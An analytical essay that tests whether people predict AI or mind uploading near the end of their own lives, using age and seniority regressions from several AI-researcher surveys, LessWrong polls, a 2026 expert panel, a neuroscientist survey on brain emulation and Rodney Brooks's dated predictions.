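Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at two major conferences in 2015, of whom 352 (21 per cent) took part in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about it. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, or by 2061.

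Grace and colleagues ran a regression to find out who gave longer waits, estimating the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors were gender, citations, seniority (counted from the start of the PhD), the region where the person took a first degree, and the form of the question. They used the logarithm of the wait, so a coefficient of 0.1 means a wait about 10 per cent longer.

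The coefficient for seniority was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131 and a p-value of 0.47. Because the inputs were standardised, this means that researchers one standard deviation more senior predicted waits about 10 per cent longer. That is the opposite of what the end-of-life claim implies, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

For comparison, the end-of-life claim implies a coefficient of about −0.2. The respondents had started their PhDs 8.6 years earlier on average. If they were about 24 at the time, their average age was about 33, which leaves 47 years for someone who expects to live to 80. The standard deviation of seniority was about nine years, judging by the t-test that compared respondents with non-respondents. A researcher nine years older than average would have 38 years left, about a fifth less than 47, which corresponds to the coefficient of −0.2.

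The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.16 to +0.35, which narrowly excludes −0.2. The survey was poorly suited to this test, because with a standard error this large, a true effect of −0.2 would have been statistically significant only about one time in three. The result is informative mainly because the estimate was positive, opposite to the predicted direction.

One reason for the weakness is that the median respondent had worked in the field for only six years, so few were old enough for the end-of-life claim to imply that AI would arrive soon. Senior researchers were also less likely to reply. The non-respondents whom Grace and colleagues checked had been in the field for 11.1 years on average.

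Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, repeated the survey in late 2019, with a few replies in March 2020. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 editions of the same conferences and received 524 responses, 289 of them with usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence. They used years since the first degree as a proxy for age.

In a regression on gender, region and years since the degree, the coefficient for years was −0.089 (standard error 0.077). Adding citations, workplace, question form and other factors changed it to −0.070 (standard error 0.087). Neither coefficient is significant, but this time the sign agrees with the end-of-life claim. The standard errors suggest that the scale was again standardised, so the table compares the results directly.

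| Survey and measure | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, years since starting a PhD | +0.097 | −0.16 to +0.35 |
| 2019, years since first degree, few factors | −0.089 | −0.24 to +0.06 |
| 2019, years since first degree, all factors | −0.070 | −0.24 to +0.10 |
| Implied by the end-of-life claim | about −0.2 | |

The 2019 survey can't rule out the end-of-life claim, because both of its intervals include −0.2. Pooling the two surveys, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a coefficient of about −0.02, with an interval from −0.16 to +0.12. This calculation uses the fuller 2019 regression, which is closer to the 2016 one, and assumes that career lengths varied as much in 2019 as in 2016. The pooled interval again narrowly excludes the full effect of −0.2, but it includes an effect half as large, which we would expect if about half of the researchers followed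 the claim and the others ignored their age.

When they include citations, both regressions compare senior and junior researchers with equally cited work. Since citations build up with age, the regressions could attribute some of the effect of age to citations. In 2016 the coefficients were −0.103 for citations and +0.097 for seniority, so if the two factors rise together, the combined effect of being older and better cited was close to zero.

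### An average that fits by accident

Taken alone, the averages in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues could have appeared to confirm that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. A typical respondent aged 33 who expected a 45-year wait would be 78 when AI arrived. That is two years before the end of an assumed 80-year lifespan, well within the five-year window that Armstrong and Sotala used.

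The match between forecasts and remaining life expectancy disappears when we divide the respondents by region. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50 per cent chance of AI within 30 years, and those who took it in North America within 74. If both groups had an average age of 33, the Asian group's forecast would fall 17 years before the end of their expected lives and the North American group's 27 years after. Differences in life expectancy could not plausibly explain the 44 years between the two forecasts. The average gap between forecast and life expectancy was near zero because the two groups' gaps largely cancelled out.

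The form of the question also had a large effect. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and named a year for each reached 50 per cent after 17 years, while those who were given periods and estimated a probability for each reached it after 34. A researcher who expected AI to arrive in a particular year, such as the year of their own death, should give roughly consistent answers to both questions. Most respondents probably had no firm date in mind and came up with one when asked.

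Kelly based the law on dates that people had chosen to publish, so surveys, which ask researchers for a date, are a weaker test of it. Someone who has spent years hoping to live until the singularity may have a firmer date than a machine-learning researcher who considers the question for a few minutes. A third of the 2016 respondents had thought very little or a little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. A survey could therefore find no effect of age among researchers in general even if the law held for a small group of enthusiasts.

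### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

Grace's team ran a similar survey between June and August 2022. It had 738 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal article on this survey and its successor. When the early results appeared online, a reader plotted the predicted wait against years of experience. The trend line rose slightly, so more experienced researchers tended to give later dates.

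The trend is weak evidence against the end-of-life claim. Another reader noticed that about ten of the people in the data had worked in AI for seven years and only one for eight, which suggests that the plot contained few people. A third asked for a test against age. A member of the survey team replied that they had no ages, only how long each person had worked in the area of AI they knew best, a measure by which the 55-year-old physicist would look like a beginner.

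The first version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger survey from October 2023. The researchers invited authors from six leading venues instead of two, and 2,778 people replied, about 15 per cent of those the invitation reached. They found that time in the field had no significant effect on forecasts for high-level machine intelligence.

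This result should count for more than the earlier ones because the 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence drew on 1,714 people, against about 260 in 2016. If answers and career lengths varied as much as in 2016, the standard error would have been about 0.05. The end-of-life claim implies an effect of −0.2, four times that size, which Grace and colleagues would almost certainly have detected. They would probably have missed an effect of −0.05. Careers may also have varied less than in 2016, which would have made the standard error larger. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

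The 2023 survey also included people who said AI would never arrive, whom the 2012 counts left out. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as a wait of 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to their analysis.

### A young group that expected to miss the singularity

Conference authors are AI experts, but most of them did not enter the field hoping to live to see a singularity. The members of LessWrong, the online forum where Armstrong posted his first test, were much closer to the people Kelly had in mind. According to *2011 Survey Results* (2011), 1,090 of them answered the 2011 poll mentioned earlier. Their median age was 25, and their median date for the singularity was 2080.

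A quarter of those who gave a date chose 2050 or earlier, and a quarter chose 2150 or later. The youngest plausible respondent was 14 and would turn 80 in 2077. At least half of those who gave a date named 2080 or later, so they would have to live past 80 to see that date. If we assume a lifespan of 80, the within-lifetime claim fails among people who had unusually strong reasons to hope it was true.

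Using Kelly's lifespan of 100 changes the result, because anyone aged 31 or under would then live to 2080, and three-quarters of the respondents were 30 or younger. The share expecting to see the singularity would probably be slightly more than half. One respondent recalled that a blank answer counted as saying that the singularity would not happen, so including the people who left it blank would lower the share.

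The survey was voluntary, so it doesn't reduce selection bias as well as inviting every author at a conference does, but it did reach people who would never have published a prediction. The responses are available as a spreadsheet sorted by age, so a reader could calculate the relation between age and predicted date without a proxy, though the narrow range of ages would limit the result.

### How dates move from one survey to the next

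Another way to test the end-of-life claim is to track predictions over time. Someone who predicts that AI will arrive at the end of their own life should keep naming the same year.

Organisers recruit new respondents for each survey in a series. If the average age stays the same, the average year of death moves one year later for every year between surveys. Under the end-of-life claim, the predicted date of AI should move later at the same pace.

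When the 2022 results came out, one reader who didn't believe in the law argued that people who did could not dismiss the survey as the usual wishful thinking. If researchers always placed AI safely beyond their own retirement, the date by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving should have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2067 in the 2022 one. According to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), it moved to 2059 instead. Believers in the law would therefore have to conclude that forecasts had in effect become eight years shorter.

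The argument is sound if the respondents' ages stayed about the same, which seems likely because the median career length was six years in 2016 and five in 2023. It holds whether the limit is retirement or death, since both dates move later at the same rate. But the discrepancy is modest, and it shrank from eight years to seven when Grace and colleagues revised the 2022 date to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning. Some of it could be chance, since each survey had a few hundred respondents and their answers varied widely.

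The table compares this shift with the others. The 2016 survey has three starting dates because Zhang and colleagues combined the answers by a different method and looked separately at people who took part twice.

| Surveys | Respondents | Change implied by the end-of-life claim | Actual change in the middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2011 | LessWrong members, larger sample | about 2 years later | 13 years later (2067 to 2080) |
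| 2016 to 2019 | conference authors, new sample | 3 years later | 2 years later (2058 to 2060) |
| 2016 to 2019 | the same 49 authors | none | 14 years later (2062 to 2076) |
| 2016 to 2022 | conference authors, new sample | 6 years later | 1 year earlier (2061 to 2060) |
| 2022 to 2023 | conference authors, larger sample | 1 year later | 13 years earlier (2060 to 2047) |

Only the comparison between the 2016 and 2019 samples comes close to what the end-of-life claim implies, and it fits the habit of saying "about forty years" just as well. Zhang and colleagues also gave the 2019 respondents an easier target, asking about machines that could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, instead of every task. With the original definition, the predicted date might have moved further into the future.

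#### The same people, three years later

The 49 people who took part twice provide a more direct test, because they aged by about three years while their expected dates of death did not change. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them with usable forecasts from both surveys. They gave these people the 2016 definition again. The forecast date should have stayed the same if people place AI near the end of their own lives, or moved about three years later if they always place it the same number of years away, but it moved 14 years later.

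Neither explanation predicts such a large change, but the group was too small to rule either out. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference using randomization tests, which are similar to the shuffling test. When they analysed the two forms of the question separately with another test, the change was significant among people who gave a probability for each period (p = 0.03), but not among those who named a year for each probability (p = 0.86), which is more like making a dated prediction.

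Organisers would need to survey more people over a longer period to tell whether researchers predict a fixed date or a fixed number of years ahead. After three years, the forecasts expected under the two explanations would differ by only three years, compared with fifteen after fifteen years.

#### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The change between 2022 and 2023 is the clearest evidence in the table. The date given for a 50 per cent chance moved from 2060 to 2047 in about fourteen months. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people who named a year for each probability and found it significant (p = .0001). The new conferences can't explain the change, because authors from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest.

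The predicted wait fell by 13 years between the two surveys, but life expectancy did not. The evidence about AI had changed, since ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rival systems appeared in the meantime. A typical 2023 respondent in their early thirties would be in their mid-fifties after the 24-year wait, far from the end of their life. The near-perfect match in the 2016 average had disappeared, though respondents were at much the same stage of their careers.

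This rules out a strict version of the end-of-life claim, in which a forecaster's death determines the predicted date, but not a milder bias. A researcher could respond to news and still prefer dates within their own lifetime, for example by moving a forecast from 2070 to 2055 when the evidence alone would justify 2060. Comparing averages across surveys can't reveal such a preference, because a change in the evidence moves everyone's date at once.

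The median singularity date in the LessWrong surveys moved by the same amount in the opposite direction, from 2067 in 2009 to 2080 in 2011, while the average age of the respondents rose by about a week. More than six times as many people took part in the later survey, so newcomers may account for much of the change. These dates, too, depended on something other than how long the respondents expected to live.

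### The expert panel of 2026

The most recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters who answer questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth round, from April and May 2026. It gives separate figures for experts, for "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, and for the public, but does not break them down by age.

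The organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. They defined AGI as a commercial system that could beat a top professional at 90 per cent or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

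These forecasts are also becoming outdated. In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, the research organisation METR estimated that one model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

If we assume a lifespan of 80, 2050 falls within the lifetime of anyone who was 56 or younger in 2026. That overstates the share who should expect to see AGI, because the median expert also allowed a 20 per cent chance that it would not arrive before 2100. We can instead estimate each person's chance of living to see it, as the critic of Kelly's chart would have wanted. The table applies the median expert's forecast to five people of different ages, with the probability spread evenly between the published years.

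| Age in 2026 | Expected year of death | Chance of living to see AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2076 | 66% |
| 40 | 2066 | 61% |
| 50 | 2056 | 48% |
| 60 | 2046 | 33% |
| 70 | 2036 | under 20% |

All five people hold the same view of AI, but only the two youngest satisfy the within-lifetime claim. A survey of conference authors in their thirties would therefore support the claim even if nobody were biased, while a survey of retired professors would count against it. Without the panel members' ages, the results cannot show whether older members give different dates.

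The panel could eventually provide a much better test than the 49 researchers did. In the 2026 round, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about the impact of AI that they had also answered nine months earlier. If the organisers asked the same people the AGI question over several years and recorded their birth years, they could check whether each person's predicted date stays fixed, moves later or changes in response to news.

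### When the wait is short for everyone

As forecasts get shorter, they fall within more people's lifetimes. For someone who expects to live to 80, the 45-year wait from the 2016 survey falls within their lifetime only if they are 35 or younger, and the 24-year wait from 2023 only if they are 56 or younger. A five-year wait does so for anyone aged 75 or younger, which includes almost everyone who makes public predictions about AI.

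Many recent predictions look only a few years ahead. The LessWrong writer jessicata compiled a list of predictions made in 2025, and a large cluster of them expected very large effects from AI by 2030. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within three years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it would probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The list is a convenience sample that favours specific claims about the near future, so it can't show how common such views are. But people who hold them need to live only a few more years for their predictions to fall within their lifetimes.

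Nearly all of these predictions would fit Kelly's law as he worded it. The dates are so close that hardly anyone expects to die before them. Counting the predictions that fit therefore no longer tests for bias, because the result would be the same whether the forecasters were wishful, fearful or indifferent.

Short forecasts are evidence against the claim that people predict AI near the end of their own lives. If a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old both name 2030, only the older one's forecast fits the claim. One reader of the list suspected that older people, especially those with a research background, tended to expect progress later than younger people did. The reader gave no figures, but the slight trend in the 2022 survey was in the same direction.

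Wishful thinking could still affect short forecasts, but a test would have to detect it another way. Suppose hope led a forecaster in 2026 to name 2032 when the evidence supported 2040. Both dates fall within the expected lifetime of anyone aged 66 or under who expects to live to 80, so the bias would not change the number of forecasts that fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

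## Whether hope of escaping death explains the dates

Researchers can also look for wishful thinking by starting from its supposed cause, the hope of escaping death. Writers have proposed two other causes of the law, which would produce different patterns.

### Three explanations for the law

Maes explained the predicted dates by people's wish to survive. That motive applies only to technologies that could prolong life, so it doesn't explain why anyone would expect flying cars or fusion power before they die.

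In The Technium, Kelly offered an explanation that doesn't involve hope, which he presented as a complication for his own law. He argued that the world now changes so fast that people can't picture it after their deaths. Forecasters describe what they can picture, so their forecasts tend to fall within their own lives. If he was right, this should also be true of forecasts about technologies people fear, so there would be no reason to restrict the law to "favorable" predictions.

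Kelly's argument also implies, oddly, that people should date the singularity after their own deaths. He thought that a society's distant utopia belongs to the period nobody can imagine, and so should always lie at least one lifespan away. The singularity got its name because nobody could imagine what would follow it, so the same reasoning should apply to it.

Protecting one's reputation, the supposed motive for predicting AI in about twenty years, could also tie predicted dates to forecasters' ages. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists this motive among several attractions of a twenty-year forecast. Twenty years is soon enough to get attention and leaves time for breakthroughs that people can only vaguely imagine, whereas a technology that will have a big impact within ten years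 is usually already in limited use.

| Explanation | Where the dates should fall | Technologies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of being saved from death | before the predictor's expected death | those that could prolong life |
| Difficulty of imagining the world after one's death | before the predictor's expected death | any the predictor can picture |
| Protecting a reputation | after retirement, with no upper limit | any bold prediction |

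Comparing predictions by age does not easily separate the hope of escaping death from concern for reputation, because both motives lead older people to predict shorter waits for AI. The motives differ over dates after the predictor's death, which are safe for a reputation but would not help someone who hopes AI will save them.

Maes's plot fits the reputational motive at least as well as it fits the hope of escaping death. The predicted dates matched the year each person would turn seventy, which for a middle-aged academic is closer to the end of a career than the end of a life. When she gave her talk in June 1993, US federal law still allowed universities to make tenured professors retire at seventy.

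The 37 gaps that Sotala published in 2012 support neither motive. Assuming a lifespan of 80, 19 of the 37 people predicted AI after their expected deaths, too late for it to save them. Assuming retirement at 67, 29 of them (78 per cent) predicted AI after their expected retirement. But the earlier chance benchmark, which used imaginary forecasters whose ages had no connection to how long they expected to wait for AI, also gives 78 per cent.

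### Whether human-level AI could save anyone

AI Impacts left open the possibility that predicted dates for uploading or the singularity vary with the predictor's age, since human-level AI doesn't by itself save anyone from death. That distinction mattered less to Maes's colleagues, who by Kelly's account expected superhuman AI to bring uploading immediately.

The hope of escaping death through AI depends on four beliefs: that the first human-level machines will improve quickly, that they will be willing to help, that uploading a mind is possible, and that the copy would be a continuation of oneself. Someone who doubts any of these has much less personal stake in when human-level AI arrives.

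Most of the researchers surveyed seem to have had such doubts. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Respondents gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The typical respondent would be 78 when the machines arrived and 108 thirty years later. AI Impacts' argument therefore applies well to conference authors, and the lack of an age pattern in their answers is weak evidence about Maes's colleagues.

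Some people now hope that superhuman AI will let them escape death without uploading. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom's commentary on the paper, *full speed ahead*, identifies its figure of 170,000 deaths a day and the prospect of radical life extension as the basis for this conclusion. Bostrom's paper is about when people should build superhuman AI, so it provides no forecast to test. But anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason to want the technology before they die, so their predicted dates for superhuman AI would provide a fair test of Maes's explanation.

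### Dates for uploading itself

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of people's ages with the dates they predict for uploading or radical life extension since Maes gave her talk. The closest substitute for her lost data is a survey that asked neuroscientists about memory.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They asked when somebody would first create a whole brain emulation of a human, meaning a digital copy that responds just as the original brain would. The median participant gave a 10 per cent chance by 2075, a 50 per cent chance by 2125 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so the survey is unlikely to have attracted mainly believers in uploading.

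The middle date is 101 years after the survey, when even a 20-year-old participant would be 121. The organisers asked people to round to a listed year, and the list jumped from 2095 to 2125, so a typical participant may have had an earlier date in mind. But even 2110, halfway between those years, would be too late for almost all of them. The within-lifetime claim therefore fails for this group on the technology that Maes studied.

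This result is also a problem for Kelly's explanation, because most participants chose a date long after their own deaths when the list of answers included one.

The survey also helps to show who believed that AI would quickly lead to uploading. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 78 years before the neuroscientists' date for human emulation. The groups had different expertise, so their forecasts can't be combined. But if most neuroscientists had agreed with the AI researchers about when machine intelligence would arrive, and with Maes's colleagues that uploading would soon follow, their date would have been close to 2047.

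Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues recorded each participant's age and included it in a set of correlations that also covered the predicted dates for emulation. Their article doesn't discuss any link between age and those dates, but it does report that older participants gave lower probabilities that a well-preserved brain would retain readable memories (rank correlation −0.23). Publishing the correlation between age and the date for human emulation, whether or not it was significant, would provide the first test of the end-of-life claim for uploading since 1993. However, neuroscientists aren't known for hoping to be uploaded, so finding no correlation among them would reveal little about enthusiasts.

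### Ways to survive without a deadline

Maes's explanation assumes that a person must stay alive until the technology arrives, but some enthusiasts reject that assumption. Cryonics is supposed to let people wait for the technology while frozen, and Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* repeats a newspaper report that Kurzweil intends to resurrect the dead, including his father. Someone confident in either possibility doesn't need an early date, so a good test of the law would also measure these beliefs.

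Few people seem confident enough to stop worrying about their own deaths. In 2014, members of LessWrong estimated the probability that an average person frozen that year would eventually be restored to life, assuming no global catastrophe. The median estimate was 12 per cent among those younger than 26 and 7 per cent among those older, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*.

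If fear of death encouraged belief in a rescue, we might expect older people to be more hopeful. Older people were less hopeful in both this survey and the neuroscientists' answers about preserved brains. This evidence is indirect, because neither question asked for a date, and many of the older LessWrong members were still decades from old age.

One participant in an online discussion of the law suggested that people who expected technology to save them from death become disappointed in their forties and fifties, when they realise that they will probably die like everyone else. Another replied that, if so, people of that age should start predicting dates centuries away. Such a change would lengthen the waits that older people predict, so it could hide a tendency among younger enthusiasts to predict the technology within their own lifetimes. A study that followed the same people into middle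 age could check whether their predictions change in this way.

Garreau described the beliefs around the singularity as almost religious, and Scientific American calls the movement a "cult" and the event the "rapture of the geeks". These are journalists' descriptions, not tests of the predicted dates. The comparison with religion suggests that believers might take their date from a shared prophecy, such as Kurzweil's 2045. The gap between that date and each believer's expected death would then vary with the believer's age, which is not what Maes reported.

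### Hope and gender in the surveys

AI Impacts suggested testing for wishful thinking more directly by checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Zhang's team scored the outcomes from −2 for extremely bad to +2 for extremely good and calculated each person's expected score. The typical score was 0.59, about halfway between neutral and "on balance good".

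They included this score in their regression of the predicted wait, which covered 289 people. The coefficient was −0.028, with a standard error of 0.123. If the scores were standardised, a researcher one standard deviation more optimistic than average predicted a wait about 3 per cent shorter, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 per cent shorter to 24 per cent longer. For somebody who would otherwise expect AI in 40 years, the interval runs from about 31 to 49 years, so the result excludes a large effect of optimism but not one of several years.

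Zhang and colleagues warned that none of the significant results in their regressions would survive a correction for the number of factors they tested. They thought the factors might be poor predictors of the dates, or that there might be too many of them for a sample of this size. Finding no effect of optimism in such a regression is therefore only modest evidence that there is none.

The score is also an imperfect measure of hope. It gives 0 both to a person who is certain that AI will make little difference and to a person who thinks extinction and extreme flourishing equally likely. If people who expect either extreme also expect AI soon, their answers would partly cancel out. The question was about humanity in the long run, so a person persuaded by Bostrom's surgery argument might have a low score because of the risk of catastrophe but still badly want superhuman AI to arrive in time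 to save them.

The end-of-life claim implies that predicted waits shorten with age among hopeful people but not among others, so even a perfect measure of hope would not be enough to test it. Hopeful people need not all name early dates, since a hopeful 33-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict a wait of 47 years, slightly longer than the combined forecast in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues had career length and expected outcome for the same people, so they could have tested whether the effect of one depended on the other, but their published regressions treat the two separately.

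The same problem affects the evidence on gender. Maes thought that mainly men wished to live on in silicon, but men and women did not differ significantly in either survey.

| Survey and group | Coefficient compared with men | Standard error | Share of respondents who were men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, women | −0.255 | 0.394 | 92% |
| 2019, women and others, all factors | −0.373 | 0.290 | 91% |

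The p-value in the 2016 survey was 0.55. Both coefficients are negative, so women gave shorter waits than men, if anything. Combining the surveys, with more weight on the more precise one, gives women's waits about 28 per cent shorter than men's, with an interval from 55 per cent shorter to 13 per cent longer. This does not support the idea that men's hopes lead them to expect AI sooner. But women made up only 5.4 per cent of the 2016 respondents. If their share was the same among the roughly 260 people behind that survey's main forecast, there were about 14 of them, far too few to show whether waits fell with age among men and not among women. Neither survey asked about uploading, so neither settles Maes's claim.

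Her observation that all the colleagues counting on the singularity were men is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If 91 per cent of a field is male, a group of ten people drawn at random from it has about a 40 per cent chance of containing no women.

### Brooks's dates beyond his own lifetime

Rodney Brooks, whose book preserved the story of Maes's talk, published several dozen dated predictions of his own in January 2018. He labelled some events "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 1 January 2050, when he would be 95. Among them was a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence in the way that a six-year-old understands it.

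Brooks is a rare forecaster who stated the lifespan to use, though he chose 95 partly because he expected to be too tired by then to argue about his predictions. He based his dates on how far each technology had already come. If nobody had demonstrated something in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off, however plausible the physics. His "not in my lifetime" list also includes regular hyperloop services between cities, which he could picture well enough to list the engineering problems. This is evidence, at least for one forecaster, against Kelly's idea that people can't forecast what they won't live to see.

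Brooks's forecasts also show how easily a checker could mistakenly find support for the law. He predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. If a checker recorded 2048 as his predicted date, the gap would be −2 for a lifespan of 95, which would fit the end-of-life claim almost perfectly. But Brooks gave only the earliest possible date, and he could have expected the robot to arrive decades later.

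Brooks had wanted to live on another planet since childhood. He predicted that the first permanent human colony on Mars would come no earlier than 2036, when he would be 81, and did not put it on his "not in my lifetime" list. In 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he called his forecasts for people on Mars wildly optimistic. He blamed the hype of the time, although his childhood wish may have made him more willing to believe it.
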